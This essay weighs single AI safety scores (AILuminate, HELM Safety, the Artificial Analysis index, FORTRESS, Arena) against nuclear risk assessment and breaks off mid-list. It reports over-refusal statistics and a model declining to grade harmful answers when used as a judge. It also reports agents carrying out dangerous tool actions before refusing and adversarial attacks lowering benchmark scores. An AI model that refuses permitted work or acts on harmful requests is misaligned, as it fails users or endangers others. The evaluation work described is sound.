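# Can a single figure summarise the safety of a general-purpose AI system?

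## What a single safety figure is and how one is made

A single safety figure is one number, grade or verdict meant to summarise how safe an AI system is. Several organisations now publish one. MLCommons, an industry association that builds benchmarks (standard tests for comparing systems), grades chatbots on a scale from Poor to Excellent. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks AI models, launched a Safety Index in December 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gives AI companies letter grades.

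A general-purpose AI system is hard to summarise because it has no fixed task. The same chatbot, built on a large language model, drafts wills, debugs code and talks at night to a teenager who is thinking of suicide. A lift, by comparison, has one job, and its engineers can list the ways it may fail. Some of the chatbot's many users mean harm, and the possible harms range from rudeness to mass casualties. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the MLCommons grades, uses twelve hazard categories, or classes of harm tested separately, including defamation, suicide, child sexual exploitation and weapons of mass destruction.

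A more capable system is not necessarily safer. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, compares GPT-5 with the much older GPT-2. GPT-5 is more coherent and knows more, but one may judge it less safe for that reason, since GPT-2 could not have helped anyone design a weapon.

### Three kinds of figure, and three things they describe

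A composite index combines the results of several tests using stated weights. *HELM Safety*, by Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, is a simple example. It takes the plain mean of the scores on five benchmarks, on a scale from 0 to 1.

A risk metric estimates how often a defined harm will occur, or how much loss to expect from it. It has a unit. Nuclear engineers, for example, calculate core damage frequency in accidents per reactor-year. Yu and colleagues make a rough estimate of the yearly loss from copyright claims against a medium-sized platform that runs GPT-4 Turbo. They multiply a 0.6% failure rate on a benchmark by the prevalence of hostile queries, the share of infringements that end in litigation, the yearly number of queries and the average damages, and get about $10,000 a year. They offer this as an order-of-magnitude illustration,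 not a prediction.

A grade or verdict sorts systems into a few ordered categories, or into two, such as "release" and "do not release". It usually comes from applying a rule to a number.

Different kinds of safety figure are easy to confuse. Only a risk metric is meant to support calculations about the probability or amount of harm. A composite score of 0.84 does not mean an 84% chance of anything, and a rise from 0.80 to 0.90 halves the distance to a perfect score but need not halve the harm that users suffer.

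A safety figure may describe a model, a configuration or a company. A model is the trained network by itself. A configuration is the model together with the filters, tools, permissions and monitoring that someone tests or uses it with. It also includes settings such as the system prompt (standing instructions that an operator places before the user's words) and the temperature (how random the choice of words is).

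Published rankings do not always keep models and configurations apart. Artificial Analysis (2026) explains in *Toward a safer future* that it tests closed models through the developer's own service, but runs open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on its own machines without safety classifiers. It sensibly aims to imitate what a motivated person could do with each, but the resulting ranking compares models that have whatever protection their developers added with models that have none. Ghosh and colleagues report a similar mixture among the systems they graded.

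Some safety figures grade companies rather than models. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) rates safety practices at nine firms and converts the letter grades to numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F. *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (eWeek, 2026) reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66. A reader cannot infer from that grade whether a particular Anthropic model will explain how to culture anthrax.

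### From one test item to an overall score

Before testing a system, a benchmark's designers choose which hazards to include. AILuminate's first version covers requests such as "How do I make a bomb?", an example Ghosh and colleagues give, but omits social bias. The designers also choose how to word the prompts. Contractors wrote 1,000 prompts for each of AILuminate's twelve categories, divided between a naive user, who simply asks, and a slightly more sophisticated one, who adds a cover story such as being a safety researcher. No prompt imitates an expert who adapts to each refusal.

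A model's score depends considerably on how the requests are put to it. HarmBench is a widely used set of harmful requests. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, HELM puts each request to the model directly, whereas the original evaluation applied 16 attack methods. When Kaiyom and colleagues tried HarmBench requests with attack text from an automated search, scores fell by 25.9% on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 0.98 to 0.88 and GPT-3.5 Turbo from 0.63 to 0.28, so the attack changed the gaps between models as well as lowering their scores.

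Some items do not ask for anything harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, reviewed 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier study, one of which asked for tips on adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activity, they thought only one clearly sought something OpenAI's policy forbade.

Next the system responds, in whatever configuration the testers have chosen. HELM runs SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 blunt requests, with no system prompt, while the original evaluation compared two system-prompt settings, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests* page. The testers also choose how many tries to allow. If a prompt has probability *p* of drawing out a harmful answer on one try, the probability of at least one harmful answer in *K* independent tries is

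1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

With *p* at 1% and *K* at 392, which is the number of responses per prompt that one study sampled, this comes to 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect in practice. With one answer per prompt, an earlier study had found that Llama 2 7B Chat failed on 31% of the 160 prompts. They sampled 50 answers per prompt at a high temperature, counted a prompt as a success for the attacker if any of the 50 was harmful, and got 83%. (The two studies did not use identical judges, so the comparison is approximate.)

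A judge, which can be a person, a classifier or a language model, then decides whether the response counts as unsafe. AILuminate uses a panel of language models, with people checking a small sample. HELM averages the ratings of two models. Kaiyom and colleagues had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge, but it graded only 73% of one model's HarmBench answers, mostly because it refused to grade the harmful ones.

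Judges make mistakes, and the mistakes need not fall evenly. Write α for the true share of unsafe responses, TPR for the share of those that the judge catches, and FPR for the share of safe responses that it wrongly flags. The rate that testers can expect to report is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems that each give unsafe responses exactly half the time, and a judge that classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. The reported rates of unsafe responses are still 46% and 60%. This happens if, for instance, the judge flags 76% of the first system's unsafe responses and 16% of its safe ones, but 90% and 30% for the second system. A reader would call the first system safer, although the difference would come entirely from the judge's errors.

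The judge's output is usually just a pass or a fail. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the benchmarks they reviewed rely mainly or wholly on pass or fail rates. The figure therefore depends on the rule for passing. Under AILuminate's rule for medical, legal, financial and electoral advice, a response passes if it includes a suitable disclaimer, whether or not the advice is true. Each failure also counts the same, so a recipe for a bomb counts no more than a legal tip without a disclaimer.

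A category's failure rate is the share of its prompts on which the system fails. AILuminate counts each failure under the prompt's category, even when a question about defamation draws out help with a crime. For the overall score, it pools all 12,000 responses. Each category has 1,000 prompts, so each carries one twelfth of the weight. This equal weighting is still a decision about the relative importance of harms. In an invented example, a system that fails on 5% of the weapons prompts and on nothing else has an overall failure rate of 50 in 12,000, or about 0.4%.

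The choice of tests can affect a safety figure more than anything within the tests. On 3 November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) looked up several models' average scores on two Stanford composites, HELM Safety and HELM AIR. GPT-5 scored 0.98 on HELM Safety and 0.93 on HELM AIR, while Grok-4 scored 0.84 and 0.40.

A further rule converts the score into a grade. AILuminate grades a system Excellent if at most 0.1% of its responses are unsafe, and sets the other grades by comparison with a reference drawn from the best-scoring small open-weight systems. A system is Very Good if it fails at most half as often as the reference, and Poor if it fails at least three times as often. For example, a system that fails 2.4% of the time would be graded Good if the reference failed 2% of the time. If the next year's reference failed only 0.8% of the time, the same system would be graded Poor,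 even if its answers were unchanged.

### The basic terms in one invented example

Suppose an assistant receives a million requests a month (all numbers in this example are made up). Testers send it 100 requests for cruel insults and 100 for help with a nerve agent. It refuses 95 of the insult requests and 98 of the nerve agent requests, so its refusal rate on harmful requests is 193 out of 200, or 96.5%.

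The testers then disguise the same 200 requests, and 30 of them get a harmful answer. That is an attack success rate of 15%: the share of deliberate attempts to obtain harmful behaviour that succeed. (An "attempt" may be a single try or several hundred, as the formula for repeated tries makes clear, and one should always ask which.)

Finally, they send 200 harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The assistant refuses 12, so its over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests it refuses, is 6%. Testers measure this because a system that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. A real system can have much more of one failing than the other. *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a risk score of 14 out of 100 and an over-refusal score of 22, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 78 for risk and less than 0.1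 for over-refusal.

None of these rates measures how often the assistant will do harm in use, which also depends on exposure, or how often each kind of request arrives. Suppose that of the million monthly requests, 10,000 ask for insults and one asks for a nerve agent, all undisguised. If the test results hold, the assistant will produce 500 insults a month (5% of 10,000) and help with the nerve agent about once every four years (0.02 times a month).

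Severity is how bad the harm is when it occurs, which is hurt feelings in one case and possibly thousands of deaths in the other. The nerve-agent answer is a tail failure, meaning one that is rare, very harmful, or both, and so has little effect on an average. Eliminating it would only lower the expected number of failures from 500.02 a month to 500.

### Meaningful for which decision, and by whom?

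Chouldechova and colleagues separate descriptions of a test from evaluations. It is a description to say that one attack succeeded 65% of the time in a test and another 40%. It is an evaluation to say that the first attack is superior, and this needs further support because it reaches beyond the prompts, settings and judge that produced the numbers. The same applies to safety scores. If one system scores 0.9 and another 0.8, what anyone may conclude from the difference depends on what they have to decide.

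The publishers have different audiences and aims. Ghosh and colleagues provide a single top grade for non-technical users who must decide whether to release, buy or permit a system. They add grades for each hazard so that specialists can see where a system is weak. Artificial Analysis wants to help users and decision-makers choose a model for their purposes. The Future of Life Institute wants to put reputational pressure on companies. Kaiyom and colleagues state that HELM Safety cannot designate any model as safe, because its tests do not cover all the risks.

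These uses require different kinds of figure. A buyer choosing between two systems needs to know only which is better for the job, so the scale does not need a unit. A regulator deciding whether to permit a system needs to know how much harm to expect from it, since the better of two systems may still be too dangerous. An insurer needs an amount of money. Whether a single figure can summarise safety can therefore be answered only for a particular decision and the person who has to make it. The figure is meaningful for that person if it gives them good reason to decide one way rather than the other.

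Four views compete over when, if ever, this condition holds:

- One comparable score is useful, because people who must choose between systems cannot work through hundreds of test results and will otherwise choose with less information.
- A figure deserves trust only if it estimates the probability and severity of harm, as reactor engineers do for accidents.
- Only a safety profile will do, that is, a report that gives each hazard its own result and does not combine them; the separate benchmarks for prompt injection, reward hacking and other hazards in the tracker that the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched in December are the raw material for one.
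- Safety does not belong to the model alone but arises, as Yu and colleagues put it, from interactions between systems, users and contexts, so that a figure for the model by itself describes the wrong thing.

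## The case for one comparable score

An official who buys a chatbot for a tax office ranks it above the others she looked at. If safety mattered to her choice, she also decided how much of one kind of safety to give up for another. The case for a single score is that buyers and officials will rank systems anyway, so it is better for somebody to do it openly, with the same tests for every system and weights that others can criticise.

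Usually no system does best on every test, so the official can't avoid weighing the separate results against each other. FORTRESS, from the data company Scale AI, is a set of expert-written requests about weapons, terrorism and crime. On its leaderboard, Knight and colleagues give each system a risk score for harmful requests and an over-refusal score for harmless ones, and lower is better on both. One table there lists 26 systems, mostly from 2024 and 2025. The official can rule out 18 of them, because for each one some other system has lower scores on both measures. The remaining eight range from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the lowest risk (12.96) and the highest over-refusal (21.07), to DeepSeek-R1, with the highest risk (74.39) and the lowest over-refusal (0.49). To choose among them, she has to decide how much a refused harmless request matters. With a dozen columns instead of two, she could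 probably rule out hardly any systems.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, notes that gains in safety can reduce accuracy and gains in privacy can reduce fairness, and that no framework exists for navigating such trade-offs. A composite index is at least a proposal for one. If its publisher also releases the separate results, anyone who disagrees with the weights can substitute others and see whether the ranking changes, which they can't do when an official weighs the results without stating the weights.

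Buyers who can't rank AI systems by safety can still rank them in other ways. Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index, a weighted average of results in knowledge work, coding, science and general tasks, at 25% each. A buyer who has that figure but no similar one for safety may well choose by capability, or by the developer's reputation. This is a guess about how people buy software, though a reasonable one.

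Reputation looks like a poor guide to how safe a model is. In a press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Adam Gleave, head of the security non-profit FAR.AI, says that there is remarkably little independent evidence on how well safeguards work, and that the gap between developers is far wider than most people assume. He had an interest in saying so because he was launching a leaderboard, but another ranking also found large gaps. Arena, a company best known for ranking models by users' votes, published its first safety ranking of agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) on 3 December 2026. According to *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a report from 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of a Chinese news site, Arena picked 735 dangerous requests out of 180,000 real conversations. It gave each request five times to each of 15 open-weight models, in a sandbox with no internet connection.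 Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, complied in 3.6% of runs, compared with 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash.

When one system complies with harmful requests twelve times as often as another, most reasonable ways of weighting Arena's requests for cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy would probably rank the two in the same order. A crude score can therefore be good enough to rule out the worst systems, even if it is useless for separating the best two.

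Comparison also needs somebody to test every system in the same way, which developers do not do on their own. In 2024 Kaiyom and colleagues looked for published results on five safety benchmarks for 24 prominent models. Of the 120 combinations of model and benchmark, only 17 had a full and current result from the developer or the benchmark's creators. Thirteen of the models, including GPT-4o, had none. Outside testers had not supplied the missing results either; the UK's AI Safety Institute had published results for five models without naming them.

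### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

The Safety Index that Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026 is the most recent attempt to supply the missing score. It measures how reliably a model refuses harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, and combines five evaluations:

- FORTRESS-AA, a version of the Scale AI test;
- CyberSecEval-AA, which draws on a public suite of cybersecurity tests;
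- Iris Safety-AA, from another public evaluation;
- OR-Bench-AA, from a test of over-refusal;
- AA-Safety-Adversarial, the firm's own test of whether refusals hold when someone applies common adversarial techniques to the request.

In FORTRESS, Knight and colleagues pair each harmful request with a harmless one on a similar topic, such as a request for a plan to repeat a crime with a request for a historical account of it. OR-Bench focuses on harmless prompts that a model may mistake for harmful ones because of their wording, according to *OR Bench*, a guide from the Qatari research institute QCRI.

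The list of harms comes from a taxonomy that Microsoft and NVIDIA drew up for companies. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) had introduced their white paper in October as a help to businesses that use open-weight models. The taxonomy has five areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias. The first version of the index draws on only two of them, and covers offensive cyber operations, self-harm, child safety, and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

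Artificial Analysis says it wanted to begin with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, and that its industry partners were most concerned about these. It omitted bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the correct response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy because so much depends on context. It left malicious tool calls, deception, sycophancy and non-consensual sexual imagery for later versions.

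This is a sensible way to build a first index, because a single score is easiest to defend where people agree on the right answer. If the firm had included political bias, a reader who disagreed with its view of neutrality would have had reason to reject the whole score, including the part about nerve agents. But the harms people agree about are not always the ones that matter most to a given buyer. Sycophancy, for example, may well affect more of a chatbot's users than weapons do.

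The launch charts show the index for 26 of 56 models. Other charts plot the index, and the refusal rate alone, against the firm's Intelligence Index, so a buyer can look for a model that does well on both safety and capability. In a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026), NVIDIA recommends the index because testing harmful and legitimate requests together helps teams check that stronger safeguards preserve useful behaviour.

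### Trading refusals against over-refusals

Artificial Analysis scores a model by a weighted mean of two rates, so that refusing everything does not earn full marks. Write *R* for the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses, *C* for the percentage of harmless requests that it answers, and *w* for the weight on refusals. The score is

*w* × *R* + (1 − *w*) × *C*.

Artificial Analysis calls this a refusal-weighted mean and says it prioritises refusals because of the nature of the harms, so *w* is above one half. If *w* were 0.7, for example, one percentage point of refusals would count as much as two and a third points of harmless requests answered.

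A model that refuses everything now scores 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70. Of two other invented systems, the lenient one refuses 80% of harmful requests and answers every harmless one, so it scores 56 + 30 = 86. The strict one refuses 95% of harmful requests but answers only 60% of harmless ones, so it scores 66.5 + 18 = 84.5. The lenient system ranks higher, although it complies with four times as many harmful requests.

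The two systems tie when *w* is about 0.73 and the strict one leads above that, so a small change in *w* can reverse their order. The table gives the scores of four invented systems at three assumed weights. Its last column uses the harmonic mean, 2*RC* / (*R* + *C*), which is low whenever either rate is low.

| Invented system | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.7 | *w* = 0.8 | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
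| Refuses everything | 50 | 70 | 80 | 0 |
| Answers everything | 50 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| Lenient (80% and 100%) | 90 | 86 | 84 | 88.9 |
| Strict (95% and 60%) | 77.5 | 84.5 | 88 | 73.5 |

HiveTrace's leaderboard for filters that separate harmful from safe content uses the harmonic mean of the two rates. A filter that blocks everything gets 0, which seems right because no one could use it. But the harmonic mean treats the two rates alike, so it doesn't give refusals the priority that Artificial Analysis wanted for grave harms.

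Real systems are close enough together for the choice of *w* to matter. One can apply the same formula to the FORTRESS leaderboard by using 100 minus the risk score in place of *R*. This is only a substitute, because the risk score is the average share of a checklist of harmful content that judges find in the answers. With *w* at 0.7, OpenAI's o3 gets 86.6 and overtakes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has the lowest risk score but gets 84.6. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads again only if *w* is above about 0.82. With *w* still at 0.7, 13 of the 26 systems, including GPT-4o, score below the 70 points that a program would get for refusing everything.

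Whether the lenient system should rank above the strict one depends on what people ask. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100,000 requests on these topics arrive and 100 of them are harmful. The strict system answers 5 of the harmful requests and the lenient one answers 20, but the strict system also refuses 39,960 harmless requests, or 2,664 for each harmful answer it avoids. Many people would accept that trade if the harmful requests were for a working nerve agent, but it would be absurd if they were for insults. If half of the requests were harmful, the strict system would refuse fewer than three harmless requests for each harmful answer it avoided.

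A fixed weight cannot be right in all these cases. A defender of the single score can reply that the publisher should choose a weight suited to the harms on its list, state it, and let others recalculate the score with a different one. I think this reply is correct, but the defender must then concede that the ranking of systems with similar scores depends partly on the publisher's judgment.

### HELM Safety

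HELM Safety, which Kaiyom and colleagues released in November 2024 to fill the gaps in their table of missing results, strikes the balance in a different way. Over-refusal enters through one of its five benchmarks, and all five count equally:

- BBQ, multiple-choice questions that test for social bias;
- SimpleSafetyTests, 100 plainly harmful requests;
- HarmBench, harmful requests that range from fraud to violence;
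- AnthropicRedTeam, a collection of attempts by people to draw out harmful behaviour;
- XSTest, harmless prompts that sound dangerous, mixed with unsafe lookalikes.

XSTest carries a fifth of the weight and only some of its prompts are harmless, so a model could refuse half of the harmless ones and lose less than 0.1 from its overall score. A model that refused everything would get full marks on the three benchmarks that contain only harmful requests, and so would score at least 0.6 overall.

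The benchmarks have equal weights but affect the ranking very unequally. In the results that the Future of Life Institute retrieved in November 2025, six leading models ranged from 0.40 to 0.98 on HarmBench, while the best and worst were at most 0.08 apart on each of the other four benchmarks. GPT-5 beat Grok-4 by 0.14 overall, and about four fifths of that gap came from HarmBench. A buyer who used the composite to compare these models across six kinds of risk would mostly have been comparing their HarmBench scores.

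HELM Safety has grown from 24 models in 2024 to 81 in version 1.17.0. But Stanford AIMS Lab now marks two of its components, HarmBench and the over-refusal test *XSTest*, as saturated, meaning that the best systems have little left to gain on them. This is a particular problem for a comparable score, because a saturated test can still expose a bad system but can't help a buyer choose among good ones that all score near the top.

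### AILuminate's grades

MLCommons avoids some of this false precision by publishing five grades. All but the highest depend on a comparison with its reference models, which makes them more useful to a buyer than a failure rate alone. Few people know whether a 1% failure rate is high, but most can understand that a system fails half as often as models they could easily get instead.

MLCommons states that a good grade indicates a risk no higher than the reference's for the hazards tested, and does not mean that the system is free of risk.

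Grades also suit noisy measurements. MLCommons reports substantial uncertainty from the choice of prompts, from mistakes by the judge, and from systems that answer the same prompt differently each time. Readers who see only five broad grades won't choose a system because it scored 0.92 rather than 0.91. But systems with similar results can still fall on opposite sides of a border between grades. If the reference failed on 2% of the 12,000 prompts (an invented figure), the limit for Very Good would be 120 failures. A system with 114 failures would get Very Good and one with 126 would get only Good, although a difference of twelve could easily be chance. Knight and colleagues instead print a margin of error beside each score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 12.96 with a margin of 2.34, and o3 scores 16.01 with a margin of 2.68, so readers should not make much of the gap.

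### Do these scores cover too little?

All three scores can be criticised for leaving out most of what people mean by safety, and their makers largely agree. Artificial Analysis describes its first version as "just a starting point". Kaiyom and colleagues decline to call any model safe on the basis of HELM. MLCommons says that AILuminate tests only the listed hazards, with artificial single prompts, and does not test sustained interactions, so it reveals little about the risks to a teenager who talks to a chatbot every night for months. On the page for its French-language test, MLCommons adds that a good performance means only that "we have not identified critical safety weaknesses".

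These statements answer part of the complaint. A ranking of systems by how readily they help with weapons, cyberattacks and child abuse is useful even if it covers nothing else, and a buyer who knows its scope can look elsewhere for evidence about other risks. The official at the tax office, for instance, would need evidence about leaks of personal data, which Artificial Analysis has left for a later release. She could use the index to discard the worst candidates and then test the others herself.

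The makers' statements cannot justify inferring how safe a system is on untested harms from its results on tested ones. The HELM results give little support to the idea that a developer who is careful about one harm is careful about all, which would make a narrow score a fair sample of a system's safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored a perfect 1.00 on AnthropicRedTeam but 0.65 on HarmBench, though both consist of attempts to obtain harmful behaviour.

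Arena's results also suggest that what a model writes can differ from what it does. When a model began by using a tool, it went along with the dangerous request 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% when it first replied in words. 凤凰网科技 also reports that in 29.5% of cases a model eventually refused but had already taken some action. A test that looked only at the final reply would record those cases as refusals. Arena calls its ranking a preview and has not yet tested closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, so buyers cannot use it to choose among those.

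## How reactor engineering puts numbers on risk

There have been too few meltdowns for nuclear engineers to estimate the risk by averaging past accidents. A reactor that has run for forty years without core damage may have had a one in ten chance of it or a one in ten thousand chance, and its record would be the same. Engineers therefore start from the failures of pumps, valves and people, which are common enough to count, and calculate how often these will combine into a severe accident. This method, called probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), is the model for those who want an AI safety figure to estimate probability and severity.

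### From a broken pipe to a damaged core

An analyst begins with a list of initiating events, the disturbances that a plant's safety systems must handle, such as a broken pipe or the loss of power from the grid. In *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, includes fires, floods, earthquakes and high winds among the typical hazards, as well as faults inside the plant.

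For each initiating event, the analyst draws an event tree, a diagram that splits at every safety system into one branch where the system works and another where it fails. The frequency of any path through the tree is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probability of each branch along the path.

Suppose that at an invented plant a small pipe breaks once in ten years, and that either of two cooling systems can then keep the core under water. Each system fails on one demand in a hundred. The core suffers damage only if both fail, so if the failures are independent the frequency is

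0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ a year,

or once in 100,000 years.

Engineers can estimate how often a reactor's cooling system will fail even if they have never seen the whole system fail. They draw a fault tree, which starts from the failure of the system and works down to the parts that could cause it. Suppose that when the system is needed, the pump fails to start 0.5% of the time, a valve sticks 0.4% of the time, and there is no electricity 0.1% of the time. Any one of these stops the system, so the engineers add the probabilities (a close approximation when they are small) and get 1%. The electricity is missing only if the grid connection is down, which has a probability of 2%, and the emergency diesel generator also fails to start, which has a probability of 5%, so the engineers multiply these two probabilities to get the 0.1%.

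Now suppose that both cooling systems take their electricity from the same supply. A tenth of each system's failures then hit the other system at the same moment. The probability that both fail is about

0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.00108,

where the first term is the shared loss of power and the second is two separate failures. With a pipe break every ten years, the core suffers damage about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ times a year, or once in some 9,000 years. That is eleven times as often as before. Yet each system still fails on exactly one demand in a hundred, and separate tests of the two would show nothing wrong.

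A third identical cooling system would cut the frequency only from 1.08 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ a year, because all three systems would stop if the shared power supply failed. An analyst who assumed the systems failed independently would expect a hundredfold cut, to 10⁻⁷ a year. Engineers call the failure of several systems from one cause a common-cause failure. The cause may also be a flood, a bad batch of valves, or a mechanic who makes the same mistake on every pump.

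Analysts next model whether the containment, the thick shell around the reactor, holds after the core is damaged, how much radioactive material escapes if it doesn't, where the wind carries it and whether nearby residents have left. If the containment at the invented plant fails early in 5% of core-damage accidents, a large early release happens 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ times a year. If such a release kills 3% of the people who live closest, each of them has about a 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ chance per year of dying soon after such an accident.

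A full PRA repeats this for a great many sequences and adds the results. To get the expected loss, analysts multiply the harm in each sequence by its frequency and add the products. The model simplifies the plant considerably. For example, a pipe break can be any size, but analysts sort breaks into a few categories and treat all breaks in a category alike.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1975, a committee under the engineer Norman Rasmussen wrote the first probabilistic risk assessment of whole nuclear plants, the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The committee estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. It put an individual's yearly chance of dying from the operation of 100 American nuclear plants below one in five billion, and compared this with everyday risks such as lightning and car crashes.

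A panel of the American Physical Society objected that the study's fatality estimates covered only the first 24 hours after an accident, and so missed cancers that radioactive caesium might cause years later. The panel also doubted the method for predicting how well emergency cooling would work. In 1978 a review group under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, told the NRC that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties. The group could not tell whether the estimate for core melt was too high or too low, but it thought well of the study's overall method and wanted the NRC to use it more.

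In January 1979 the Commission accepted many of the criticisms, withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost coolant through a small leak. The operators misunderstood what was happening, and part of the core melted. Rasmussen's committee had found that small leaks were more likely than large ones to cause a loss of coolant, and that analysts had to allow for operators responding badly.

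The accident was therefore good evidence for the committee's list of ways in which a reactor can fail, but much weaker evidence for the committee's estimated frequencies, since one meltdown is compatible with a wide range of rates. In 1982 the consultants Science Applications Inc. concluded that the probabilities in WASH-1400 were too low, while the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, thought the consultants' own figures were too high by a factor of 30. The NRC still returned to the method, and in the 1990s every American plant submitted a PRA.

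### A number or a curve?

Expected loss multiplies an accident's frequency by its size, so it treats a small, frequent accident and a huge, rare one as equally bad if the products are equal. In 1967 Reginald Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed a limit that was stricter on large accidents. He plotted the frequency of accidents against the amount of radioactive iodine they release, and drew a line across the chart to separate tolerable accidents from intolerable ones. On his line, a release ten times as large had to be about 32 times as rare. A line of equal expected release would require it to be only ten times as rare.

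The same slope can be applied to deaths. Suppose society tolerates an accident that kills one person once every hundred years. An accident that kills 10,000 people once in a million years has the same expected loss, 0.01 deaths a year. But on Farmer's slope, an accident 10,000 times as bad has to be a million times as rare. That means once in 100 million years, so this accident happens a hundred times too often.

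In *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), the American risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick defined risk as a set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. They objected to the common formula that risk is probability times consequence, because multiplying the two discards information needed to make a decision. They preferred to rank the scenarios by severity and add up their frequencies, starting with the worst, to produce a curve showing how often the damage will reach or exceed each level.

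The table does this for an invented plant with three possible accidents.

| Accident | Frequency a year | Deaths | Expected deaths a year | Frequency of at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10⁻⁴ | 10 | 0.001 | 1.101 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Medium | 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 0.001 | 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Large | 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 0.001 | 10⁻⁷ |

The expected loss is 0.003 deaths a year. A plant that had only the small accident, but three times as often, would have the same expected loss but could never kill 10,000 people. This difference is visible in the last column but not in the total.

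Kaplan and Garrick thought that even one curve was not enough, because analysts are unsure of the frequencies. They proposed a family of curves, each with a stated degree of confidence. They also admitted that no list of scenarios is complete, and suggested adding an entry for everything the analyst had not thought of. The frequency of that entry seems hard to estimate with much confidence, but listing it at least makes clear that the frequency isn't zero.

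If the curves of two designs cross, one design has more small accidents and the other more large ones, so somebody still has to choose between them. Farmer's line is one rule for choosing. A regulator that wants a simpler rule will probably end up with one number or a few.

### The health goals and their substitutes

The NRC adopted such numbers in a 1986 policy statement. In the memorandum *Implementation of the Safety Goals*, the Commission's secretary, Chilk (1990), explains that the Commission aimed to define an acceptable level of radiological risk. The Commission also believed that the public would have more confidence in nuclear plants if people knew what level counted as safe enough.

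Two health goals cover people who live near a plant. Their risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents, or 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year. Their risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of their cancer risk from all other causes, or 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year. One member of the public quoted in NRC (2026), the agency's replies to comments on a new licensing rule, complained that the origin of these figures was unclear. They follow from annual US death rates of about 5 in 10,000 for accidents and about 2 in 1,000 for cancer, which were roughly correct in the 1980s.

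To check a plant against these goals directly, an analyst has to model the weather and the evacuation as well as the reactor. The NRC therefore lets operators of ordinary water-cooled reactors use two frequencies from earlier in the chain of events:

- Core damage frequency (CDF) is the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that severely damage the reactor's fuel. It stands in for the cancer goal, and the guideline is 10⁻⁴.
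- Large early release frequency (LERF) is the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year in which a large amount of radioactive material escapes before the people nearby have had time to leave. It stands in for the goal on prompt deaths, and the guideline is 10⁻⁵.

The substitution works only if the chance of death after core damage or a large early release is low enough. A plant with a CDF of 10⁻⁴ meets the cancer goal if a damaged core gives the average neighbour at most a 2% chance of a fatal cancer, since 2% of 10⁻⁴ is 2 × 10⁻⁶. By the same arithmetic, a plant with a LERF of 10⁻⁵ meets the prompt-death goal if a large early release gives the average neighbour at most a 5% chance of prompt death. The substitute and the goal can also give different results. In the invented plant with the shared power supply, the pipe-break sequence alone exceeds the CDF guideline, although a neighbour's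 risk of prompt death from it is about a third of the limit.

According to NRC staff, the two health goals do not address the environment, the protection of workers or safeguards matters. In a paper on possible changes to the policy, NRC staff (1998) cited Chernobyl as evidence that environmental damage can be a major cost to society. The 2011 Fukushima accident drove more than 100,000 people from their homes, but its radiation killed few, if any. A regulator who judged that accident only by the health goals would miss most of the harm.

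The goals are also annual averages, and according to the same staff paper, risk can be much higher for short periods, such as mid-loop operation, when the operators of a shut-down reactor lower the water in its cooling pipes. If a plant's core damage frequency is normally 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year but is fifty times as high for 1% of the year, the average is about 3 × 10⁻⁵. That is well within the guideline, although a third of the year's risk falls in less than four days.

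### One number among five principles

The NRC's best-known instructions for using these frequencies are in the 2018 guide, which engineers know as Regulatory Guide 1.174. It applies when the operator of an existing plant wants to change the terms of its licence, for instance to test a pump less often. NRC staff expect the change to satisfy five principles:

- It complies with current regulations, unless the operator is asking for an exemption.
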